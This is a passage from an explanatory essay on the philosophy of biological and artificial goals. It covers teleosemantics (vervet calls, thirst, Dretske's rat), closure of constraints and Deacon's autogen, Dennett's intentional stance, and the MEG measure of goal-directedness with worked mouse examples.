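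Suppose the monkeys are so cautious that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Natural selection could easily produce such monkeys, though Papineau does not claim that real vervets are like this. Say looking up does a monkey one unit of harm in lost time and energy, failing to look up when there is an eagle does 500 units, and only one call in 100 coincides with an eagle. Responding to 100 calls then does 100 units of harm and prevents 500, so monkeys that respond will do better than monkeys that ignore the calls, even though 99 calls in 100 are false.

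When a monkey gives the eagle call at a cloud, the call is false because looking up in response helped monkeys' ancestors only on the rare occasions when there was an eagle. Those occasions explain why monkeys still respond to the call, though companions that look up at a cloud waste the effort. An account based on causes would have to say that the call means "eagle, cloud or aeroplane", so the monkey that called at the cloud would have been right.

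A function can go unfulfilled most of the time. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising an egg is still their function. So an outcome can be a system's purpose even if the system hardly ever reaches it. This is hard to account for if a system's purpose has to be the state it usually ends up in.

Looking up also requires gravity and oxygen, but the call does not seem to mean that there is oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of Millikan's interpreters answer that only conditions specific to the signal belong to its content. This would exclude oxygen, which is present whether or not there is a call.

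### What a desire is for

Beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's.

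Millikan distinguishes descriptive representations from directive ones. The consumer of a descriptive representation can do its job in the usual way only if the world already matches the representation. With a directive representation, the consumer's job is to make the world match. Some simple signals are both, plausibly including the vervet's call, which works as a report of an eagle and as an instruction to look up.

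Papineau gives desires a larger role by making the content of beliefs depend on them. On this account, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind those actions. This requires a separate account of what satisfies a desire. A woman who walks to the fridge may want milk and believe the fridge contains milk, or want beer and believe it contains beer. Either pair explains the walk, and in either case she will satisfy her desire if her belief is true. Papineau compares relying on this link alone to solving one equation with two unknowns.

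On the teleosemantic account, a desire is for the effect that it has the biological purpose of producing. This means that some past selection process favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. Thirst, for example, led our ancestors to drink water, which kept them alive, and their descendants inherited the capacity for thirst. Thirst is therefore a desire to get water, even in someone who dies in a desert without finding any.

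Selection can also happen through individual learning. If a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because pressing has brought it food, the purpose of its pressing is to get food, even though no ancestor of the pigeon ever saw a bar.

#### Which effect counts

Thirst leads to drinking, which leads to survival and then to offspring. Selection favoured thirst because of this whole chain, so a teleosemantic account has to explain why thirst is a desire for water rather than for survival or offspring.

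Papineau answers that each component of an organism has a specific function, an idea he takes from Neander. This is the most immediate effect that the component is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it still appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood rather than to supply the body with oxygen, because a failure to supply oxygen might be the fault of the lungs. Similarly, thirst has fulfilled its function once it has got water into the body, even if the stomach then malfunctions and the water does no good.

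This handles the far end of the chain better than the near end. The arm movement that lifts the glass is even more immediate than the drinking, but nobody wants water for the sake of moving an arm. A defender could reply that thirst produces different movements on different occasions, such as lifting a glass or kneeling at a stream, and that all of them get water into the body. That seems a good reply, but it relies on plasticity, which belongs to the system-property view.

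Specific functions also explain why people have so many goals that are useless to their genes. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau imagines highly intelligent beings whose only desire is to pass on their genes, and who choose every action by working out how it serves that end. Humans instead pursue short-term goals such as warmth, sex and chocolate ice-cream, perhaps because calculating reproductive success directly would have been too hard for our ancestors. Pursuing these goals promoted reproduction well enough in the past. It no longer reliably does, and people go on eating chocolate even when they know that it will only make them fat. So teleosemantics does not imply that everyone secretly wants to reproduce, even though reproduction explains why they have their desires.

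#### Desires with no useful history

Critics point to desires that seem to lack the right history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a man's entirely new desire to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, and the desire for suicide, which never helped anyone to reproduce. Other desires, such as the desire for sunny weather or the desire to change the past, cannot help bring about what is desired.

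Papineau could reply that desires are made up of concepts. Once some basic beliefs and desires have content, the concepts in them do too, and people can recombine these concepts into desires that no selection process favoured. According to the encyclopedia, this reply still needs to be worked out in detail. It also changes the theory, because the desire for sunshine no longer gets its content from its own function, and only the basic desires fit the original definition.

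The philosopher Paul Pietroski objects that a desire's function may differ from its content. He imagines simple, colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Pietroski thinks these kimu want to see something red, since they would happily walk over to a red flag planted among the snorf. On Millikan's theory, however, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, because it helped the kimu only when it led them somewhere without snorf.

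Papineau replies that the content depends on what else the kimu can do. If they use their colour vision for many purposes, such as finding apples, it represents red. If it only gets them up the hill, there is less reason to object to "no snorf here". But the idea of a specific function seems to favour Pietroski even in the simple case, since the kimu are safe as a result of reaching something red, much as hydration results from drinking.

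The kimu are in nearly the same position as the plankton, which follow the light and thereby avoid predators. If we identify the goal of the plankton's movement with the benefit that explains it, we lose the distinction between the two, which an experimenter can demonstrate with a lamp. To keep that distinction, a selectionist needs to say that the goal is the specific function and the benefit is a later effect.

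### Dretske on learned causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske based his account of content on the information that a state carries. In his sense, one state indicates another only if the first never occurs without the second under the relevant background conditions. A state therefore can't indicate something that isn't so, but it can fail to fulfill its function of indicating something. For this reason, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

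Some bacteria showed that a history of selection was not enough to settle what a trait has the function of indicating. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and lead them down into oxygen-free mud. Oxygen kills them, so someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free mud is, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and the history of selection fits both descriptions.

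In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that learning can give an internal state a content that explains what an animal does. This happens when learning makes the state a cause of movement because of what the state indicates. Suppose that a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a lamp is on. The lamp already produces a certain state in the rat's brain, which at first has no effect on its paws. As the rat is rewarded, the state begins to cause pressing *because* it indicates that the lamp is on, and it thereby acquires the function of indicating this. If an experimenter later triggers the state while the lamp is off, the rat presses the lever because it misrepresents the lamp as on.

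For Dretske, a desire for a result is the state that makes that result rewarding. Hunger is a desire for food because it makes food rewarding, so hungry rats repeat whatever got them food. For Papineau, a desire is for the result it tended to bring about in the past. The two accounts usually agree, because an animal that finds food rewarding will tend to get some.

Papineau and Dretske disagree about inherited behaviour. A young cuckoo migrates to Africa without having met its parents. On Papineau's general account, selection among its ancestors can give content to the states that guide it. Dretske thought that such a history could explain why the bird is wired as it is, but could not make the content of those states a reason for what this bird does. A tern that has learned where its breeding site is would be a better candidate for having a reason. Dretske's view explains why learned goals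 seem more fully the animal's own, but it is awkward that two birds on similar journeys should differ so much in this respect.

Dretske's strict notion of indication also fits vervet alarm calls badly. If only one eagle call in 100 coincides with an eagle, the call does not indicate eagles. Millikan's theory requires only that the calls matched eagles often enough to help the monkeys that responded.

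### Replacing selection with optimisation

A broader version of teleosemantics drops the emphasis on biology and appeals to optimisation of any kind. Here, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. That process could be evolution, an animal's learning, a person choosing words, or the training of a neural network (discussed in a later section).

The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it explains why representation runs in one direction. In information theory, an accurate tide table and the tides carry the same amount of information about each other. But the table is about the tides, and not the reverse, because its compilers adjust the figures to fit the tides. For desires, the adjustment goes the other way, as it does with a shopping list. The list is about groceries because the shopper changes what is in the basket to fit it.

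Appealing to optimisation lets teleosemantics easily cover artefacts and symbols that someone invented yesterday. This need not bring in a mind, because some processes optimise without one. However, "optimise" can suggest an aim, so the theory needs a definition that doesn't rely on aims. Flint's definition is one possibility, since it uses only basins of attraction and small target sets. A symbol's content would then depend on the attractors of the process that shaped it, and teleosemantics would rest on the attractor view instead of competing with it.

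The vervet example also raises a problem for the word "accurately". Natural selection made the cautious monkeys better at surviving by making their calls less reliable. A process that optimised the call for accuracy would have removed most of the false alarms. The broader version therefore does better if it keeps the role of the consumer and says that the call is about the condition in which responding to it is beneficial.

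### Does selection produce anything?

*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) argues that selection is only a passive filter that lets some traits through and not others. Organisms must do the physical work of growing, staying alive and reproducing before there is anything to filter. Selection also needs a surplus of offspring, antibodies or connections between neurons, which organisms must spend energy to produce. The objection applies to Garson's generalised theory as much as to the original one.

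García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that the selected-effect view leads to a regress. It explains the function of today's hearts by the success of earlier hearts, but those hearts succeeded because they were already doing something useful. If that was their function, a still earlier history of selection is needed to explain it, and so on. They prefer to explain function by the work an organism does at each moment to hold off its own breakdown. On this account, a mammal's metabolism has the function of keeping the animal warm because it replaces the heat now escaping through the skin.

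The regress is the easier part to answer, because the chain of explanation can end in an effect that was useful before it was a function. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, describe how this could happen in the evolution of the eye. Simple light-sensitive cells came first, with the function of detecting light. Then a fold in the surface made them sensitive to the light's direction. This was only a lucky benefit at first, but it became a function once selection had favoured folded eyes because of it.

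They say the same about mutations that produce a wholly new ability in one step, which they consider very rare. Such an ability is useful straight away, but there is nothing it is supposed to do. This would be their answer to Dong and Piccinini, whose mutant bacterium can digest a new sugar. The drawback is that the first such bacterium and its distant descendants could be physically alike, yet only the descendants' ability would have a function. By the same reasoning, Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person that forms by chance, has no functions (see the later section on this case).

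Garson agrees with Neander that selection can make a new trait more likely by multiplying its precursors. Suppose that a second mutation occurs in one birth in a million and helps only animals that already have the first. If ten carriers of the first mutation are born in each generation, the second will take about 100,000 generations to appear among them. If selection has raised the number to 500,000, it will take about two. Selection does not cause the mutation, but it affects where and when complex traits appear, so the charge that selection produces nothing is only partly right.

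Garson also concedes that natural selection explains why there are stripes among zebras, but probably not why one particular zebra has stripes. That depends on the animal's genes and development. This concession matters more for goals than for functions. The same should hold for the tern. Selection can explain why terns in general return to their breeding sites, but this tern's flight is explained by its memory, muscles and the food it burns.

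A selectionist can accept this and still say that history determines which of the flight's many effects is its purpose. Work alone does not determine that, since the tern also does work when it flies into a window. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would add that the work must help to maintain or reproduce the organism. But the tern's long flight to the asphalt uses up its reserves and gains it nothing, and a heart that has stopped does no work. They believe their account can deal with malfunction, though they say it needs further analysis.

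## Goals as constraints in a system that maintains itself

The heart pumps blood through the arteries that feed its own muscle, so its beating helps to keep it alive. On the constraint view, circles like this are the source of purpose, and a body's goals depend on how it works now, regardless of what its ancestors did. Each heartbeat affects only what comes after it, so the circle doesn't require causes that work backwards in time.

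However, circles of cause and effect are common, and most don't seem to have a purpose. In the water cycle, for example, rain flows into rivers, rivers flow into the sea, and water evaporates from the sea and falls again as rain. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, use the idea of a constraint to explain how a living body differs from the water cycle.

### Constraints and closure

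A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it over the period considered. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out intact, so it is a constraint on that reaction, whereas the molecules it acts on turn into something else. The same structure can be a constraint over one period but not over a longer one. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent defence of the view, gives the example of skin, which holds in heat and water from one minute to the next without changing much. Over a month or so the body replaces the skin's material, so on that time scale the skin is itself a process that other structures channel.

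Constraints allow energy to do useful work. In a steam engine, the steam drives the piston only because the cylinder stops it from expanding in every direction. The engine does not rebuild its cylinder, but an organism uses some of the work to make and repair its own constraints. Mossio and Bich call this closure of constraints, meaning that the constraints in a system depend on and maintain one another. Blood circulation is an example.

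| Constraint | What it channels from second to second | What keeps it working and in repair |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Pushes blood into the arteries | Oxygen and nutrients that arteries bring to the heart muscle |
| Blood vessels | Direct blood to the tissues | Nutrients that reach the vessel walls because the heart pumps |
| Breathing muscles | Draw in air, from which the blood takes up oxygen | Blood that the heart and vessels deliver to these muscles |

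None of these structures changes much during a single heartbeat. Over days and weeks, the body breaks down and replaces much of their protein, which it can do only while all of them keep working. If one fails completely, the others soon fail too.

For Mossio and Bich, a part's function is what it contributes to this mutual maintenance. Pumping is a function of the heart because the rest of the body depends on it, but nothing depends on the heart's thumping sound. Barandiaran and Rama add that the body needs the heart to pump at a suitable rate, so a heart can malfunction without stopping. The injured pineal gland is a harder case, as it was for Cummins, because the rest of the body may adjust until it no longer depends on the gland.

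The water cycle lacks closure because it does not make its own constraints. The slope of the ground determines where a river runs, but the river did not produce the slope. Rivers do dig their beds, but Mossio and Bich point out that there would be a water cycle even if rivers did not do this.

A candle flame is a less clear case. It keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax that fuels it and draws in fresh air. Mossio and Bich leave open whether flames and hurricanes constrain themselves. They accept that such a system would have a minimal kind of purpose if it did constrain itself, though its parts would have no functions because there would be no division of labour between them.

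The goal of a system with closure is its own conditions of existence, or at least those it helps bring about. Mossio and Bich use this to object to the cybernetic account, which defines the goal of a regulating mechanism as the range of values it maintains. That definition applies equally whether an engineer chose the range or an organism would die outside it. A thermostat remains intact in a room at 10 degrees, but a human body that cools to 10 degrees soon loses the organs that kept it warm. The body therefore has a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

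### Deacon's autogen

Even a bacterium has thousands of interacting molecules, which makes it hard to see what its purposes depend on. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has therefore designed a much simpler system on paper. The autogen resembles a virus, but needs no host. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, describe a version that works like this:

1. Two catalysts produce each other. Catalyst F turns one raw material into catalyst C, and C turns another raw material into F. The more there is of either, the faster both form.
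2. The reaction that makes F also leaves a by-product, G. Molecules of G fit together by themselves into a closed shell, as the proteins in a virus's shell do.
3. Shells grow best where G is most plentiful, which is where the catalysts are working fastest. A shell is therefore likely to close around some of the catalysts that produced it.
4. The closed shell cuts the catalysts off from raw materials. The reactions stop and the autogen becomes inert.
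5. If the shell breaks where there are raw materials, the catalysts start working again. They make more of each other and more G, which forms a new shell. If the contents have spread out a little, two autogens may form instead of one.

In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023), Deacon and García-Valdecasas explain why the model needs two processes. A self-organising process tends to use up whatever drives it. On their own, the catalysts would exhaust the raw materials or drift apart, and the growing shells would exhaust the supply of G. In the autogen, the catalysts replenish G, and the shell stops the catalysts before they run out of materials or separate. If the catalysts scatter too widely before a new shell closes, the autogen is permanently lost.

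The autogen is a proposal that Deacon has been developing since 2006. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call it a "molecular thought experiment". Mutual catalysis and self-assembling shells both occur in living things, and the two authors think chemists could test the combination, but they don't report that anyone has made an autogen in a laboratory.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argue that the autogen represents its end. They use "represent" as molecular biologists do when they say that a stretch of DNA represents a protein, without implying a mind. They locate the representation in the arrangement by which the catalysts supply the shell and the shell protects the catalysts, which they call the hologenic constraint. The constraint doesn't depend on particular molecules, since repairs may eventually replace them all. When the shell breaks, the constraint survives in the loose pieces and limits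 which reactions happen next, and those reactions restore the intact autogen. They compare this to a driver's intention to cross town, which leaves most details of the route open but rules out most of the places the car could go.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon find three features of representation in the autogen. It has its own persistence as a target, it preserves its form while its material changes, and it responds differently when it is broken and when it is whole. The second is the most convincing, because it shows how the general form of an outcome can exist in a system before the outcome does. Counting the third as representation seems generous, because a broken shell simply lets in raw materials, which restart the reactions. A sceptic could describe the sealed autogen as an attractor without mentioning representation. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reply that other self-organising systems,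 such as crystals, do no work to counter damage. But a broken crystal can also regrow in a suitable solution. The clearer difference is that the autogen makes its own shell material, whereas a crystal needs a supply of ready-made molecules.

### From staying alive to finding a drink

Closure gives an organism the very general goal of keeping itself going, but it does not yet give a tern the goal of reaching one stretch of the Virginia coast. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* even excludes prey and shelter, which animals often seem to seek, from an organism's intrinsic ends, because the organism needs them but does not produce them.

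Barandiaran and Rama try to fill this gap by extending self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. A habit helps to maintain itself because each repetition strengthens the brain connections that make the next one easier. An animal has a web of habits that support one another, and Barandiaran and Rama treat maintaining this web as the animal's most general behavioural goal.

More specific goals are second-order constraints, meaning they channel how an animal uses its habits. Barandiaran and Rama picture a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, guided by slopes that its own weight changes. A goal is like a hollow in the sheet that attracts behaviour for a while and disappears once the animal gets there, as the goal of drinking does when thirst is satisfied. They call this a transient attractor. They don't think being an attractor is enough to make something a goal, because an attractor alone leaves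 no room for error (discussed in a later section).

They also discuss a migratory bird whose breeding ground climate change has made unusable. They argue that the place can still guide the bird, because the attractor is a feature of how the bird responds to its surroundings. The same could be true of the tern that flies to the asphalt.

Goals are nested, with some serving as means to others. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can get each in more than one way. If there is no ginger ale in the fridge, the guest can try a shop and then a café. If every option fails, the guest has to satisfy the broader goal another way, perhaps with iced tea. Real goals overlap more than this, so Barandiaran and Rama regard a neat hierarchy as a simplification.

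They set three conditions for behaviour to be directed at a goal:

1. **Initiation.** The goal has to shape the behaviour from its beginning. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but then bends down in order to pick it up.
2. **Execution.** The behaviour must show plasticity and persistence.
3. **Termination.** What the agent does next must depend on whether it has succeeded. After success it moves on to something else. After failure it may adjust its method, try another or abandon the goal. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle forever does not meet this condition.

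The agent must be capable of all this, but does not have to do it every time. The main addition to the system-property view is the termination condition, which makes failure useful evidence about an agent's goal.

### The A-not-B error

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often searches at A again. The error is more likely after more rounds at A, and usually disappears at around 12 months.

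The error depends heavily on the infant's body. Infants don't reliably make it when they only have to look for the toy, and they make it less often if they stand for the B trials after sitting for the A trials. If someone moves them to the other side of the table after the A trials, they tend to search correctly at B, because they still go to the same side of their own body. Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who explain the error as a conflict between a memory of earlier movements, which draws the infant towards A, and a short-term memory of the toy, which draws it towards B. The infant may look at B while reaching for A. On this account, the infant fails to coordinate looking and reaching with the goal of getting the toy, and this can count as a mistake without any reference to natural selection.

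Evidence that infants meet the three conditions comes from several experiments. When experimenters moved a target that infants were heading for, the infants changed course. Infants who face steep slopes or stairs find other ways to get where they are going, although Barandiaran and Rama found no A-not-B study that included obstacles. After searching in the wrong place, infants look at adults more, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Experimenters also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then turn to B. This would be the best evidence that infants want the toy, but little has been published on what they do after a mistake if nobody starts a new trial, and a simple experiment could fill this gap.

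On Barandiaran and Rama's own account, a habit has the goal of repeating itself. Reaching for A satisfies that goal, so it is a mistake only if the infant's goal is to get the toy. What the infant does next matters because one that only wanted to repeat the movement would have no reason to look up in surprise or to try B.

It is less clear what self-maintenance adds. Failing to find a toy hardly threatens an infant's survival or its web of habits. Barandiaran and Rama suggest that failures leave traces that could eventually endanger an agent's identity, but the explanation of the A-not-B error does not depend on this claim. The case supports their three conditions much better than it supports the claim that all goals ultimately derive from self-maintenance.

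### Who benefits?

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that purposive activity is for the good of some individual, whereas closure only describes parts that keep one another going and does not identify anyone who benefits. Suppose molecule A helps to produce B, B helps to produce C, and C helps to produce more A. The new A molecules are not the old ones, so the old ones have gained nothing, and the "set" of molecules is just an abstraction. García-Valdecasas uses this example against an earlier theory of self-producing systems, but thinks that closure also leaves open who benefits. It is also not enough for one thing to be necessary for another, since hearts are necessary for heart attacks. García-Valdecasas holds that an individual needs a higher-order constraint that keeps the other constraints together, as in the autogen.

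Mossio and Bich wrote before this objection, but their account suggests a reply. The heart attack example is the easiest to answer, because no constraint in the body depends on heart attacks. The beneficiary is the organisation itself, which would cease to exist if its activities failed. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* also describes a kind of higher-order constraint, in which some parts of an organism regulate others, for example by changing its metabolism when the food supply changes.

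But the beneficiary can't be a fixed set of constraints. A tadpole loses its gills and tail and grows lungs and legs. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* draws on the idea that the animal remains the same individual because a continuous causal process links each stage to the next. At every stage the goal is to maintain the animal in its current form, and a tadpole is not merely a means of producing a frog.

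This reply works for one tadpole as a whole, but Mossio and Bich accept that cells also have closure, and that ecosystems might. When the tail disappears, its cells die while the animal lives on. Closure therefore leaves several possible beneficiaries, and something else has to determine whose good counts. Pacific salmon raise the same problem, since the beneficiary of spawning would have to be a family line rather than the fish.

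The autogen does not clearly do better. García-Valdecasas and Deacon treat both the single autogen and its lineage as individuals, so there are again two candidates when a broken autogen becomes two. They also have to explain why persisting is *good* for the autogen, since the chemistry establishes only that it persists.

### Machines that do not maintain themselves

Mossio and Bich call the purposes of artefacts extrinsic. A knife is for cutting because people make and use knives for that, and cutting does nothing to keep the knife in existence. Barandiaran and Rama accept that a machine can be goal-directed towards an end that someone else has set, but deny that it is genuinely purposive. A robot that stops after completing its task may only have followed its instructions, and whether it succeeded may not matter to it.

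A trained neural network would be in much the same position. Its parameters constrain its computations, since they determine what it does with each input and normally stay the same while it runs. But the computations do not maintain the parameters, which remain in storage whether the outputs are good or bad. On the constraint view, any goals the network has are derived from the goals of the people who trained it or use it.

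Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that kills innocent people is a problem for this view. The weapon steers towards these people and corrects its course, yet it seems to have neither an intrinsic purpose of hitting them, since it doesn't maintain itself, nor an extrinsic one, since its designer didn't want it to hit them. A defender can reasonably call this mere steering and reserve "purpose" for systems whose existence depends on what they do, but then the constraint view doesn't explain everything that people call a goal.

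The view does not rule out machines as such either. *A Matter of Time* treats intrinsic purpose as one test among several, not as one that can separate every organism from every possible machine. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already maintains one condition of its own activity, though its motor and wheels still wear out. If it could also rebuild its motor, wheels and repair tools, it would be much closer to closure. Mossio and Bich expect that any physical system that achieved closure would be complex enough to count as living, or nearly so.

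## Goals as attributions that predict behaviour

On the constraint view, a robot vacuum cleaner heading for its charger may have no purpose of its own. Its owner can still predict where it will go by supposing that it wants to recharge and believes the charger is behind the sofa. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He held that if we can reliably predict what a system does this way, it has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of and however it came about.

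*Agents and Philosophy* contrasts the intentional stance with Dennett's two other strategies. An engineer who takes the physical stance predicts the cleaner's behaviour from the laws of physics and present conditions, such as its battery charge and the friction of the carpet. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will work as designed, and so expects it to turn when something presses its bumper. The owner takes the intentional stance because it gives good predictions with much less effort.

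Dennett set out the procedure in the essay *True Believers* (1981):

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals if its beliefs are true.

The tern ought to want to nest where it nested before. It also ought to believe the site is still there, since it has been away all winter. So we can predict that it will fly to the asphalt. A missed goal is easy to explain on this view, because an agent that acts rationally on a false belief often fails to get what it wants.

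*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's conclusion that a system this strategy predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The general position, called interpretationism, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that makes sense as rational, given those beliefs and desires.

An obvious objection is that this view attributes goals too easily. Dennett raised it with the example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern behaves exactly as such an agent would, but we already knew it would stay put, so treating it as an agent doesn't improve our predictions. The same is true of a marble in a bowl. A thermostat is closer to the borderline, which Dennett did not think was sharp.

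Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that any behaviour at all is rational given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. If the tern flew out to sea and drowned, we could say that it wanted to drown. This is why the word "ought" matters in Dennett's procedure. The observer can't choose whatever beliefs and desires fit the behaviour afterwards, but has to start from those that a rational agent would have in that position. (A later section considers whether this standard, or the observer's own mind, brings back the intentionality that the account was meant to explain.)

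### Real patterns

Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail. On this view, goals can exist outside the predictor's mind even if they depend on what helps someone to predict.

For example, take a row of 1,000 dots that alternate between black and white, except for ten dots that have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Stating the rule and listing the ten exceptions is much shorter, because each exception takes only about ten bits. The pattern is imperfect, but it allows this shorter description even if nobody notices it.

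Dennett thought beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone, and so foresee the finger movements and sounds with which the broker orders shares. They would still miss something if they did not see that many other movements and sounds would have placed the same order. What they would miss is close to plasticity, so Dennett's patterns overlap with those that Nagel and the cyberneticists described.

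The attribution view doesn't explain why such patterns exist. Something must make the tern behave as if it wanted to reach its breeding ground, and the other three positions offer candidates, such as a history of selection. A defender of the attribution view can accept any of these explanations but denies that it is what makes the breeding ground a goal.

### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha asks whether goal attributions in biology state objective facts, reflect an anthropomorphic bias, or serve as a heuristic, a way of thinking that helps even if it isn't literally true. The second and third options are versions of projectivism, the view that people project goals onto nature. Psychological studies give this view some support by suggesting that people, from a young age, see intention and purpose even where there is none.

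Okasha's verdict depends on the case. Some animals probably act on inner representations of a goal, and for them the attribution is literally true. For the hunting spider *Portia*, the attribution reflects bias. The spider seems to study the ground and plan a detour to its prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that it chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule, based on whether horizontal lines are in view, so explaining the detour by a plan misrepresents how the spider works.

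Honeybees illustrate the heuristic. Worker bees eat eggs that other workers lay, and biologists may say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks that a bee doesn't really want anything, but the description still captures a real pattern, because natural selection has shaped most of an organism's traits to serve one end, its reproductive success. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. It can break down, for example in an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, and it would baffle a biologist who assumed that all the ant's behaviour served the ant.

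Dennett's position doesn't fit neatly under any of the three options. It resembles the heuristic option, because it judges goal attributions by their usefulness, but Dennett rejected the contrast between really having a goal and behaving in every way as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right about this, but that some attributions can still be clearly anthropomorphic.

The spider example shows how both could be true. If someone arranged horizontal lines to lead away from the prey, a spider following the rule would presumably go the wrong way, whereas a spider with a plan would not. We would then make a false prediction if we took the intentional stance. If the goal were purely our projection, attributing it to the spider could not be wrong in this way, because the attribution would depend only on how the spider seems to us.

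### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They call behaviour goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the behaviour well by supposing that it optimises that function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. In slightly simplified notation, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

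MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

- **π** is the system's actual policy, meaning how likely it is to make each choice in each situation.
- **U** is the utility function.
- **d** is a decision, **s** is what the system observes before making it, and **n** is the number of options.
- **π′** is a model policy, which describes how a system optimising U might behave. There is one for each level of success, from the worst possible to the best, and each is the most random policy that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
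- **log π′(d | s)** measures how well the model predicted the decision. It is zero if the model was certain of the choice, and more negative the less likely the model considered it.
- **log(1/n)** is what a prediction that treats all the options as equally likely would get. Subtracting it shows how much better the model does than chance.
- **Σ** adds up the results if there are several decisions, and **E** takes the average over what happens when the system follows π.
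- **max** means that we use the model policy that predicts best.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares and can see which one contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be in either. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each model policy goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour has the same probability as the mouse.

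For a mouse that chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time, the best model's average is 0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25, which is −0.56 using natural logarithms. A coin-flip prediction averages log ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.13.

| Correct choices | Best model's average | Coin-flip average | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 75 per cent | −0.56 | −0.69 | 0.13 |
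| 100 per cent | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the policy is goal-directed rather than random. Suppose the second mouse makes 15 correct choices out of 20. A mouse that goes for the cheese three times in four is about 14 times as likely to produce this record as one that chooses at random. A mouse that always goes for the cheese is about a million times as likely as a random one to make 20 correct choices out of 20.

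A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to do so by accident as a mouse that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a system may score higher just because it had more of them.

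The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the decisions are at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one, provided that any utility function over each outcome is allowed. For example, if a thirsty animal's movements affect its survival only through the water it drinks, they are at least as directed at water as at survival. This fits Papineau's claim that thirst is a desire for water.

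But the same reasoning applies to effects even closer to the decision, such as the movements of the animal's legs. At the extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by leaving the system's actions out of the outcomes they consider. That is sensible, but the observer then has to decide where actions end and outcomes begin.

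### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid where there isn't any. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that searches hard does no better than one that wanders about. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because every behaviour is optimal for an outcome that the system can't affect. The formula avoids this by giving both mice a score of zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally directed at the cheese.

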